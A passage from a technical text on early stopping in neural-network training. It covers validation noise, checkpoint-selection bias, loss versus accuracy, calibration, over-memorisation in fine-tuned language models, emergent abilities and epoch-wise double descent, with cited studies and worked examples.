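Some of the bumps in a validation curve come from the network, since each training step can help on some examples and hurt on others. Others come from the limited size of the validation set. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent examples is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 90% is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 examples, 0.95 points with 1,000, and 3.9 points with 60.

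The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is less noisy than this, because both are tested on the same examples and give the same result on most of them. Only examples that exactly one checkpoint gets right affect the difference. If these make up 2% of the 10,000 examples and the two checkpoints are equally good, the standard error of the difference is √(0.02/10,000), or 0.14 points. A run whose accuracy improves by 0.02 points per epoch gains only 0.1 points over five epochs, so a patience of 5 could easily stop it while it is still improving.

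Noise can also prolong a run. Suppose the true accuracy has levelled off and the measured values fluctuate independently around it. Each of the first t values is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest one sets a new record with probability 1/t. Such false records are common in the first few evaluations, and each one resets the counter.

A larger validation set reduces both problems but leaves fewer examples to train on. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017) point out in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that the right size is hard to choose because it depends on how much the loss varies between examples. Prechelt's remedy was to use the validation set only to find a reasonable stopping time, then add its examples to the training set and train again from scratch. This uses all the examples for training, but it assumes that the same stopping time suits the larger set.

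### Optimism from picking the best checkpoint

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy favours checkpoints whose measurement error happens to be positive, so the selected checkpoint's measured accuracy tends to be too high. If 100 checkpoints were all exactly 90% accurate, with independent measurement errors that had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest measured accuracy would be about 90.75% on average. The checkpoints of a real run are evaluated on the same validation examples and make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, but still upward.

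An exercise in Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, distinguishes three cases. A run that always returns the checkpoint from epoch 100 makes no choice based on the validation set, so its validation error is an unbiased estimate. A run that trains for a fixed number of epochs and returns the best checkpoint uses the validation set to choose, as does a run with patience. With patience, the number of candidates also depends on the validation results.

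Theorems in the same textbook limit the damage by extending the Hoeffding guarantee, which covers one model chosen in advance and fails with probability at most δ. With T checkpoints, the proof allows each of them a failure probability of δ/T, so that the total is still at most δ. All T guarantees then hold together, including the one for whichever checkpoint the trainer picks. The margin becomes

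√( ln(T/δ) / 2n )

With patience, nobody knows T beforehand, so an equal division of δ is impossible. Instead, checkpoint t gets a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)). The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total is again δ however long the run lasts. If the rule returns checkpoint t*, the margin is

√( ln(t*(t* + 1)/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 validation examples and δ at 5%, the margin grows from 1.2 percentage points for a single model to 1.9 for the best of 100 checkpoints. For a run stopped by a patience rule, the margin is 2.0 points if the chosen checkpoint is the 10th and 2.5 if it is the 100th. The margin depends on the number of checkpoints only through a logarithm, so picking a checkpoint from a long run does little harm when the validation set is large.

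Both formulas need a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, so they do not apply directly to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. The validation set also must not influence training. Many training runs lower the learning rate whenever the validation loss stalls, which makes every later checkpoint depend on the validation data. An untouched test set gives an unbiased estimate even when either condition fails.

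### Which validation measure to watch

A network trained with cross-entropy may have to meet an accuracy target, but the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy is often not the most accurate. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing that checkpoint. They used 26 tabular datasets, each with at least 1,000 rows, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. The tabular networks had one hidden layer and between 0.3 and 50 weights per training example. The image network was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design.

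They trained every network for its full number of epochs and recorded the validation and test results throughout. This let them compare two procedures on the same run. In post-hoc selection, the validation measure picks a checkpoint from the whole run. In patience-based stopping, with a patience of 20 epochs, the same measure also decides when the run ends. The shortfall is the relative loss in test performance:

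shortfall = (best test value in the run − test value of the chosen checkpoint) / best test value in the run

A shortfall of 0.183 means that if the best checkpoint had a test accuracy of 80%, the chosen one had about 65%. Apicella and colleagues report the 95th percentile, which only one run in twenty exceeds, so their figures describe bad cases and not typical ones. These are the results for accuracy in networks trained with cross-entropy:

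| Data | Procedure | Chosen by validation cross-entropy | Chosen by validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Post-hoc | 0.183 | 0.018 |
| Images | Patience of 20 | 0.183 | 0.030 |
| Tabular | Post-hoc | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| Tabular | Patience of 20 | 0.171 | 0.198 |

On images, choosing by accuracy was far better under both procedures. On tabular data, it was slightly better when the whole run was available but slightly worse when accuracy also determined when to stop training.

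The study does not isolate the reason for this reversal, but a likely one is that accuracy changes in coarse steps. The smallest tabular datasets left only about 135 examples for validation, so accuracy moved in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. Cross-entropy can improve slightly at every epoch while accuracy stays the same, and an epoch that only ties the best accuracy counts toward the patience limit. A patience of 20 epochs is also very short for runs of up to 20,000 epochs.

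The most extreme reversal came from image networks trained with C-Loss, a bounded penalty that limits how much any one badly wrong prediction can contribute. The target was macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight. When macro-F1 was used only to choose a checkpoint from the full run, the 95th-percentile shortfall was 0.037. Using it to decide when to stop as well raised the shortfall to 0.972, so the worst runs lost almost all of the achievable score.

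For image networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing by validation C-Loss gave an accuracy shortfall of 0.016 under both procedures, about as good as choosing by validation accuracy. Because C-Loss is also a loss, being a loss rather than an accuracy does not by itself explain the problem with cross-entropy on these images.

The shortfalls slightly overstate what a better rule could recover, because the best test value in each run is selected from many measurements and partly reflects chance. This matters for a shortfall as small as 0.018 but can hardly explain one of 0.183. The study also covers only one patience setting and one deep network, and no language models. Within those limits, Apicella and colleagues make a good case for treating choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop as separate problems. Someone who has enough compute for the full run can choose the checkpoint by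 the target metric, but someone who must stop early may do better with a smoother signal or a much longer patience.

### Stopping without a validation set

When labelled examples are scarce, holding any out leaves even fewer for training, so several rules try to find the stopping point from the training data alone. A test set is still needed to estimate the model's accuracy, because these rules only indicate when to stop.

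The rule from Mahsereci and colleagues uses the gradients. At the weights where the population loss is lowest, its gradient is zero. The gradient measured on M training examples will generally not be exactly zero there, because those examples are only a sample. If individual examples' gradients for one weight have variance σ², their average has a variance of about σ²/M. Once the measured gradient is no larger than this sampling error, it probably reflects the peculiarities of the training set more than any real slope. For D weights, with measured gradients g₁, …, g_D, the rule is to stop when

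(1/D) × sum over the weights of ( M × g² / σ² ) < 1

For example, with M = 400 and σ² = 4, the sampling error of a gradient is 0.1. A measured gradient of 0.3 contributes 9 to the sum, which favours continuing, and one of 0.05 contributes 0.25, which favours stopping. When training uses small batches, the batch size replaces M. Estimating the variances adds about 25% to the computation in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

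The gradient rule worked best where data were scarce. On a breast-cancer dataset with 200 training examples, holding out 60 for validation gave such a noisy estimate that the validation loss fell throughout the run and never indicated when to stop. The gradient rule stopped somewhat early, but because it could train on all 200 examples, it reached a lower test loss than the other run did at any checkpoint. Mahsereci and colleagues also trained a network with about 12 million weights on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. In three runs with small batches, the gradient rule did at least as well as a validation set of 10,000 images. It stopped too early in a run that computed each gradient on the full training set.

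The rule assumes that training passes through a better model before reaching the lowest training loss. The gradient statistics show how far the training optimum is likely to be from the true one, but not in which direction. Mahsereci and colleagues broke the assumption by choosing starting weights from which the test loss levelled off but never rose. Any early stop was therefore harmful, but the rule still ended training early.

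*Label Wave* is an early-stopping method for data with many wrong labels. It counts how many training examples get a different prediction from one epoch to the next. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, observed that this count falls while the network learns the general pattern. It then rises when the network starts to fit the wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled examples. The method averages the count over several epochs and returns the checkpoint at the first minimum of that average, using a patience setting to confirm that the count has started to rise.

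In tests on seven image collections and one set of news texts, with up to 80% of the labels wrong, *Label Wave* chose a checkpoint within one percentage point of the best test accuracy in the settings tabulated. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, ordinary cross-entropy training reached 81.6% with *Label Wave*. Validation-based stopping reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Part of *Label Wave*'s advantage comes from training on the data that validation would hold out. The method assumes that wrong labels are common enough to cause a visible disturbance, and with clean labels the minimum that marks the stopping point may not exist.

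Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, base their stopping rule on activations, the outputs of the units inside the network. After each epoch, they compute how strongly each pair of units' activations correlate across the training set. They treat these correlations as a weighted network of connections, summarise its loops, and measure how much the summary has changed since the previous epoch. They stop training once this change has failed to shrink by more than a chosen threshold for a set number of epochs.

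The tests used small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and the two CIFAR datasets. In a comparison with 5% of the MNIST data for training and 5% for validation, the simplest version of the rule stopped training about three epochs earlier than a rule based on validation loss, and the resulting network was 1.6 points more accurate. In another MNIST comparison, it again stopped about three epochs earlier, but the network was 0.7 points less accurate. The rule is based on the assumption that a network generalises best once its internal correlations settle. They could also settle after the network has memorised its training labels, so results on these small image classifiers do not show that the rule would detect overfitting in general.

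## When loss and accuracy disagree

The third premise is that the loss tracks the metric of interest. This can fail even when both are computed on the same task and the same held-out examples. Cross-entropy depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its predictions are correct, so one confident mistake can raise the loss by any amount while adding only one error to the accuracy count.

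### Same answers, different loss

In a problem with two classes, let the margin m be the log-odds that the model gives to its chosen label. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) if the prediction is correct and ln(1 + e^m) if it is wrong, which is larger by m.

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 test examples right by a margin of m and the other 5 wrong by the same margin. Then

average loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05 × m

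| Margin m | Probability given to the chosen label | Loss on a right answer | Loss on a wrong answer | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.499 | 95% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.199 | 95% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.302 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 0.500 | 95% |

As the margin m grows from 3 to 10, the average loss more than doubles, although the model gives the same 100 answers. The loss on each right answer is already close to zero and can barely fall further, while the loss on each wrong answer rises by about one unit for every unit of margin.

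The less accurate of two models can also have the lower loss. A model that is right 90% of the time, and always right or wrong by a margin of 2.2, has an average loss of 0.325. A model that is right 95% of the time, and always right or wrong by a margin of 10, has a higher average loss of 0.500.

### Why training keeps raising the margin

Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by 1.1 raises every training margin by 10% and lowers the training loss. This holds however large the weights are, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging them.

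The growth is slow. For a large margin, the loss on a right answer is close to e^(−m). Take a single training example whose margin equals a single weight w, starting at zero, and let t be the number of steps times a small learning rate. The weight grows at the rate e^(−w), which gives

w = ln(1 + t) and loss = 1/(1 + t)

The margin reaches 3 at t = 19, 6 at about t = 400 and 10 at about t = 22,000.

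Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the same pattern holds for any dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Over t steps of gradient descent, the length of the weight vector grows like ln t and the training loss falls like 1/t. The vector's direction, which alone determines the predictions, approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, but the error in direction shrinks only roughly like 1/ln t. Accuracy on new data can therefore keep changing long after the training loss has become negligible.

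If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows like ln t, so the validation loss must eventually rise. Soudry and colleagues observed such a rise in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% |
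| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by over a quarter. Of these six checkpoints, the one with the lowest validation loss has the highest validation error. If wrong answers account for nearly all of the loss, the average loss per wrong answer rose from about 4 to about 13, which corresponds to a probability of less than two in a million for the right label.

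This may also be why Apicella and colleagues found that validation cross-entropy was a poor guide to the most accurate checkpoint on images. They cite earlier work that found validation loss rose while accuracy stayed stable because a small group of examples had extreme losses. That would also explain why C-Loss, which is bounded, was a better guide.

The theorem covers only part of deep learning. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended it to networks of any depth whose layers are all linear. For ordinary networks, Soudry and colleagues proved it only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer. They also found that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the maximum-margin separator in a small example. The theorem also does not cover training with weight decay, because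 the penalty on large weights gives the total loss a minimum at finite weights.

Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error and ignoring a rise in validation loss. This advice is sound only if the direction of the weights is still improving, and with noisy labels the direction may be getting worse. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more input features than training examples and partly random labels. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the expected loss and expected error on new data both fell at first, then rose as the model began to fit every label.

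They also proved that, for a broad class of such problems, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the required accuracy if training stops at the right time, but exponentially for any classifier that fits all the training labels. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, so it is a theoretical benchmark that can't be used in practice.

In this setting the loss does give a one-sided guarantee about the error:

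error − lowest possible error ≤ √( 2 × (loss − lowest possible loss) )

The loss and error here are expected values on new data. A loss within 0.0002 of the minimum guarantees an error within 2 percentage points of the best possible, but the error may still be near its minimum when the loss is high. Interpreting a rising validation loss therefore requires knowing how much of the rise comes from changes in the model's confidence alone.

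### Calibration and refinement

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the examples to which it gives an 80% chance of being cats really are cats. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard decomposition of the expected loss:

loss = calibration error + refinement error

The refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by applying a fixed correction to the model's probabilities, such as replacing every 99% with 95%. It measures how well the outputs separate the classes. The calibration error is the rest of the loss, which the best such correction would remove.

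In the example with 95 right answers, the best correction is to replace the model's confidence with its actual accuracy, 95%. That gives a margin of ln 19, or about 2.94, and a loss of 0.1985. The refinement error is therefore 0.1985 at every margin in the table. At a margin of 10, the calibration error is 0.30, and it accounts for the whole rise in loss between margins of 3 and 10.

One common correction is temperature scaling, which multiplies the model's log-probabilities by a single number and then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. The trainer chooses the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. At a margin of 10, multiplying by 0.294 brings the loss back to 0.1985. Accuracy doesn't change because the labels stay in the same order.

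Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different epochs. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, calibration error was lowest early in the run, while refinement error kept falling. The epoch with the lowest validation loss was a compromise that minimised neither error.

Their remedy is to ignore calibration until the end:

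1. After each epoch, fit the temperature on the validation set and record the validation loss after scaling.
2. Keep the checkpoint for which this scaled loss is lowest.
3. Apply temperature scaling to that checkpoint.

They compared this method with choosing the checkpoint by ordinary validation loss, applying temperature scaling to the final model in both cases. These are test results averaged over ten runs of 300 epochs. WideResNet is a wider variant of the same kind of network, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes:

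| Network and data | Loss, chosen by validation loss | Loss, chosen by scaled loss | Accuracy, chosen by validation loss | Accuracy, chosen by scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |

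The new rule lowered the loss by 2% to 4%, and accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 but barely changed on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the two rules performed almost equally well.

The researchers also tested 196 tabular datasets. The advantage became clear only in datasets of at least about 10,000 examples, a size that left 1,600 for validation. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, partly because fitting even one number can overfit a small validation set. Choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy often gave a poor loss on the tabular data, even after temperature scaling.

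Berta and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes, the refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration also requires the right length. Training changes direction and length at once, but they need not reach their best values together, so the two errors can reach their minima at different times. The calibration error usually reaches its minimum first when most inputs are about equally informative, as it did for images, while the refinement error usually does so when only a few inputs are informative.

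### Over-memorisation in fine-tuned language models

Loss and accuracy can also disagree when language models write out solutions, because a problem can have many correct solutions. Loss is usually reported here as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On a mathematics test, researchers compute perplexity on one reference solution for each problem, while accuracy depends only on the final answer. A model can give the reference solution a very low probability and still reach the right answer with a different solution.

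In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term over-memorisation for cases where test perplexity rises while test accuracy holds. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 worked mathematics problems from MetaMathQA. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Between epochs 3 and 10, accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, while perplexity on the same test rose to about 4.5 times its earlier value, an increase of 1.5 in the loss per token.

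Their explanation is based on the gradient of cross-entropy. Each update raises the probability of the next token in the training solution and lowers that of every alternative, including tokens that begin an equally valid solution. After many epochs, the model can still produce one valid solution, but the others have become very improbable.

A smaller learning rate delayed the effect without preventing it. Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rise in perplexity was steeper for larger models. Other tasks gave similar results:

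| Task | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), epochs 2 to 10 | 1.82 to 4.08 | 47.0% to 50.6% correct |
| GPQA (science questions), epochs 2 to 10 | 4.51 to 40.53 | 21.6% to 25.0% correct |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests), epochs 1 to 10 | 2.90 to 21.88 | 5.9% to 10.8% win rate |

The GPQA result is weak evidence, because guessing on its four-option questions would also give 25%. The AlpacaEval result is stronger evidence, because its score depends on the whole response and still rose.

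The higher perplexity did go together with losses in other respects. Compared with the checkpoint from epoch 3, the one from epoch 10 had these weaknesses:

- Its average accuracy on six other mathematics benchmarks was 58.1%, down from 60.2%. A fall of 5.9 points on one of them accounts for about half of the difference.
- When the researchers added a neutral opening phrase to the GSM8K prompts, its average accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 74.1%.
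- The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.204, up from 0.145.
- An attack that uses the loss to tell training examples from unseen ones ranked a random pair correctly 72.2% of the time, up from 58.5%. Guessing would give 50%.
- Its outputs were less varied. When the researchers drew three or more solutions per problem, it was less likely to produce at least one correct answer.

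The first two differences are small enough that sampling error could explain much of them, but the changes in calibration and privacy are substantial. Raising the sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, did not fully make up for the loss of variety. The later checkpoint still did worse when Ruan and colleagues raised the temperature and had a second model pick the best of several solutions.

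The best checkpoint therefore depends on its intended use. In another LoRA run, validation perplexity was best at epoch 2 and validation accuracy at epoch 9. The later checkpoint was 1.3 points better on tests similar to the training data and 2.7 points worse on the other benchmarks. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, the later checkpoint was 3 points better on the similar tests and no worse on the others. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity stays within a set range.

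They also tried two remedies. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 gave 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the other benchmarks, better than either checkpoint alone. The second remedy multiplies each token's training loss by one minus the probability the model already gives it, so that well-learned tokens count for less. This more than halved the test perplexity at epoch 10 without lowering accuracy on GSM8K.

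### Smooth progress behind a threshold

The opposite disagreement is also possible: the loss improves steadily while accuracy stays near zero and then seems to jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact-match accuracy = p^10 = e^(−10 × loss per token)

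| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90.4% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 halves the loss but adds less than 3 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds almost 50 points. On a test with 200 questions, a model at p = 0.5 would most likely get none right, so its accuracy would not show the progress it had made up to that point.

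Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller language models and appears suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. On the same model outputs, a metric that gives no partial credit shows a jump where a continuous one shows gradual improvement. For example, Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems.

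Some jumps in performance still appear when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of four-option exam questions in English and Chinese, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. When they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, a metric with no threshold, performance began to improve at the same loss.

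They also tried the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. It improved before the take-off, but to no better than 0.75. A model that gives each of the four options 25% scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, while one that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore lower its score to 0.75 just by spreading its guesses evenly, without knowing more about the answers.

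The two findings are compatible. A continuous metric removes a jump only if the probability of the right answer was rising all along, as it was in the ten-token example but not on these exams. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task. Anyone with saved checkpoints can test a particular case by plotting the probability of the right answer beside the accuracy. If both stay flat and then rise together, the metric did not cause the jump, and the second premise, that the present trend will continue, was false.

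## Epoch-wise double descent: test error that falls, rises and falls again

The trend in held-out performance can break through a sudden jump in test accuracy or through epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises for a long stretch and then falls again. The training loss does not reveal either turn because it does not follow double descent, as *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) points out.

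### Training time and model size

The name comes from a related pattern in model size. When researchers train ever larger networks to completion, the final test error can fall as size increases, peak at the size where a network can only just fit the training set, and then fall again. The earlier regression example, in which extra irrelevant variables raised the error on new inputs, showed the rise to such a peak.

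*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) offers an intuition for the peak in test error. Theory supports this intuition for linear models. At the critical size, there is effectively only one way to fit the training data, and forcing the model to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its overall structure. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that predicts well on new data despite the wrong labels.

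The model-size curve compares different finished networks, so it matters for choosing which network to train, while the epoch-wise curve follows a single network through training and matters for deciding when to stop. Double descent can appear in one curve but not the other. On CIFAR-100 with no added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in the model-size curve of their ResNets but no epoch-wise double descent.

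### The CIFAR experiments

Their main experiments used ResNet-18 and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the size of the networks through their width, the number of filters in each layer. Before training, they gave up to 20% of the training images a random wrong label, which stayed the same in every epoch. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a constant learning rate, without weight decay or dropout.

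On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the course of a ResNet's test error depended on its size:

- **Small networks**, which could not fit the training set, improved throughout.
- **Medium networks**, which barely reached zero training error, improved and then got worse, so an early checkpoint was best.
- **Large networks** improved, got worse and improved again.

The large networks' test error peaked at about the time their training error approached zero. These curves show the rate of wrong answers, so the networks' growing confidence, which can raise test loss on its own, does not explain the peak. More label noise made the peak taller, and it appeared with several optimisers and learning-rate schedules. It did not appear in any of the runs without added noise in the paper's summary table, and Chou and colleagues also found that it disappeared when they removed the noise.

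### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed one quantity to cover both forms of double descent. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

effective model complexity = largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training, so complexity grows as training continues. A network might be able to fit 10,000 noisy examples after 20 epochs, 50,000 after 100 and 200,000 after 1,000.

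According to their hypothesis, anything that raises the complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set. When the two are about equal, raising the complexity may lower or raise the error. With 50,000 training examples, training the invented network further could raise its test error around epoch 100 but would lower it again much later.

The hypothesis explains why data augmentation (random changes to the training images), label noise and extra examples all moved the peak of the model-size curve towards larger networks, since each makes a training set harder to fit. It also explains why early stopping usually hides the peak, because a run that stops early never reaches the critical range.

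The hypothesis explains little, however. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε, no formal definition of "well below" and "well above", and no full understanding of what sets the width of the critical range. A later review, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), still calls the hypothesis informal. In practice, researchers find the range by observing where the error rises. The hypothesis also does not explain why a network that has just fitted thousands of wrong labels should improve with further training.

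### Two speeds of learning

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give such a reason for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and many more examples than inputs. As in the earlier example of early stopping, gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and fits the coefficients of high-variance inputs first. Let u be the share of the distance to the least-squares value that a coefficient still has to cover after t steps. For a small learning rate,

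u = e^(−st), where s = learning rate × variance of the input

Let θ be the true coefficient and θ + e the least-squares estimate, where e comes from noise in the labels. After t steps the coefficient is (1 − u)(θ + e), so it misses the true value by

(1 − u)e − uθ

The coefficient's contribution to the expected test error is the average square of this miss, multiplied by the variance of the input. The noise e averages zero, so the cross term vanishes and leaves

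contribution = b·u² + v·(1 − u)²

Here b is the error from ignoring the input, and v is the error from fitting its share of the noise completely. As u falls from 1 to 0, the contribution starts at b, drops to a minimum of bv/(b + v) when u = v/(b + v), and then rises to v. This is the U-shaped curve of ordinary overfitting. The training error depends on the distance to the least-squares value, and its excess over its final level is (b + v)u², which keeps falling as u falls.

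The test error adds up one such U for each input. If the inputs come in a fast group and a slow group, the two Us reach their minima at different times. Suppose the fast group has b = 1 and v = 0.5, and the slow group has b = 1 and v = 0.05. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 10, for instance, 50 fast inputs and 5 slow ones would give these values of v. Let s be 1 for the fast group and 0.0001 for the slow group:

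| Time t | Fast group | Slow group | Test error above the noise floor | Training error above its final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Test error rises between t = 1.1 and t = 10 because the fast group is fitting noise while the slow group has barely begun to learn. The error falls again once the slow group learns real structure. The fast group remains overfitted, and its contribution to test error stays at 0.50 to the end.

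A model with 55 coefficients cannot match 1,000 noisy labels, and at t = 10 its training error is still well above its final value, so the peak in this example is unrelated to fitting the training set exactly. Heckel and Yilmaz therefore reject effective model complexity as the cause of epoch-wise double descent. They also found that the variance of the five-layer network, the part of its test error that comes from sensitivity to the particular training data, rose throughout training, whereas in the usual account of model-size double descent it rises and then falls.

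Two other papers reach the same conclusion with different linear models. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, put noise only on the fast features because this produces a hump. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derive formulas for the error of a model with two groups of features. When they made the slow group so slow that the model practically never learned it, the second descent disappeared, leaving a single U-shaped curve.

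These derivations apply to linear models. A deep network learns its features during training, so nobody can read b, v and s directly from it. The evidence that the same mechanism operates in deep networks comes from experiments that change the learning speeds and check whether the hump in test error disappears.

### Removing the hump

In the two-group example, the fast group's error is lowest at u = 1/3 and the slow group's at u = 1/21. If each group had its own learning rate, set so that both reached these minima at the same time, the test error would be 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38. That is well below the 0.55 at the end of the original run, because the fast group no longer fits its noise while the slow group catches up. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, in their formula, no choice of learning rates and stopping time gives a lower error than aligning the minima in this way. The ideal rates depend on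 the unknown b and v, so in practice a trainer has to find good ones by trial.

In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers before it. Lowering the last layer's learning rate removed the hump in test error, and the best test error during the run was lower than with equal rates for all layers. Lowering the rates of the later half of the layers in ResNet-18 also removed the hump.

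Stephenson and Lee tried removing the slow features. They reduced the CIFAR-10 training images to their 100 largest principal components, the patterns that account for 90% of the variance between images and mainly capture their coarse structure. The hump in test error disappeared and ResNet-18 could still fit the training set, but test error was considerably higher, so the discarded detail was useful.

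At each point in training, their other method used an approximate formula to replace the last layer's weights with the values they would reach after endless training on the current features. This removed the hump at every level of label noise they tried, from 0% to 40%. Test error was also lower than in standard training when the labels were noisy, and about the same when they were clean.

Stephenson and Lee call this a counterexample to the effective-complexity hypothesis, because the procedure eventually fits the whole training set without a hump in test error. But the informal hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall in the critical range, so the result mainly shows how little the hypothesis predicts there.

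Weight decay also changes the shape of the curve. Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels for 1,000 epochs and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. Strong weight decay prevented overfitting, intermediate weight decay gave a single U-shaped curve, and weak weight decay gave double descent.

Their linear analysis suggests why. For a penalty of (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights), stopping after t steps has roughly the effect of raising λ by 1/(learning rate × t). Weight decay therefore holds even an endless run near the point that an unpenalised run reaches at

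t = 1/(learning rate × λ)

In the two-group example, a limit near t = 1 would keep the run close to its first minimum, one near t = 100 would leave it at the top of the hump, and one near t = 100,000 would let it complete both descents. A moderate amount of weight decay could therefore be worse than none. Weight decay also does not always prevent double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues still saw it in a convolutional network trained with weight decay and 20% label noise.

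### Clean and wrongly labelled examples

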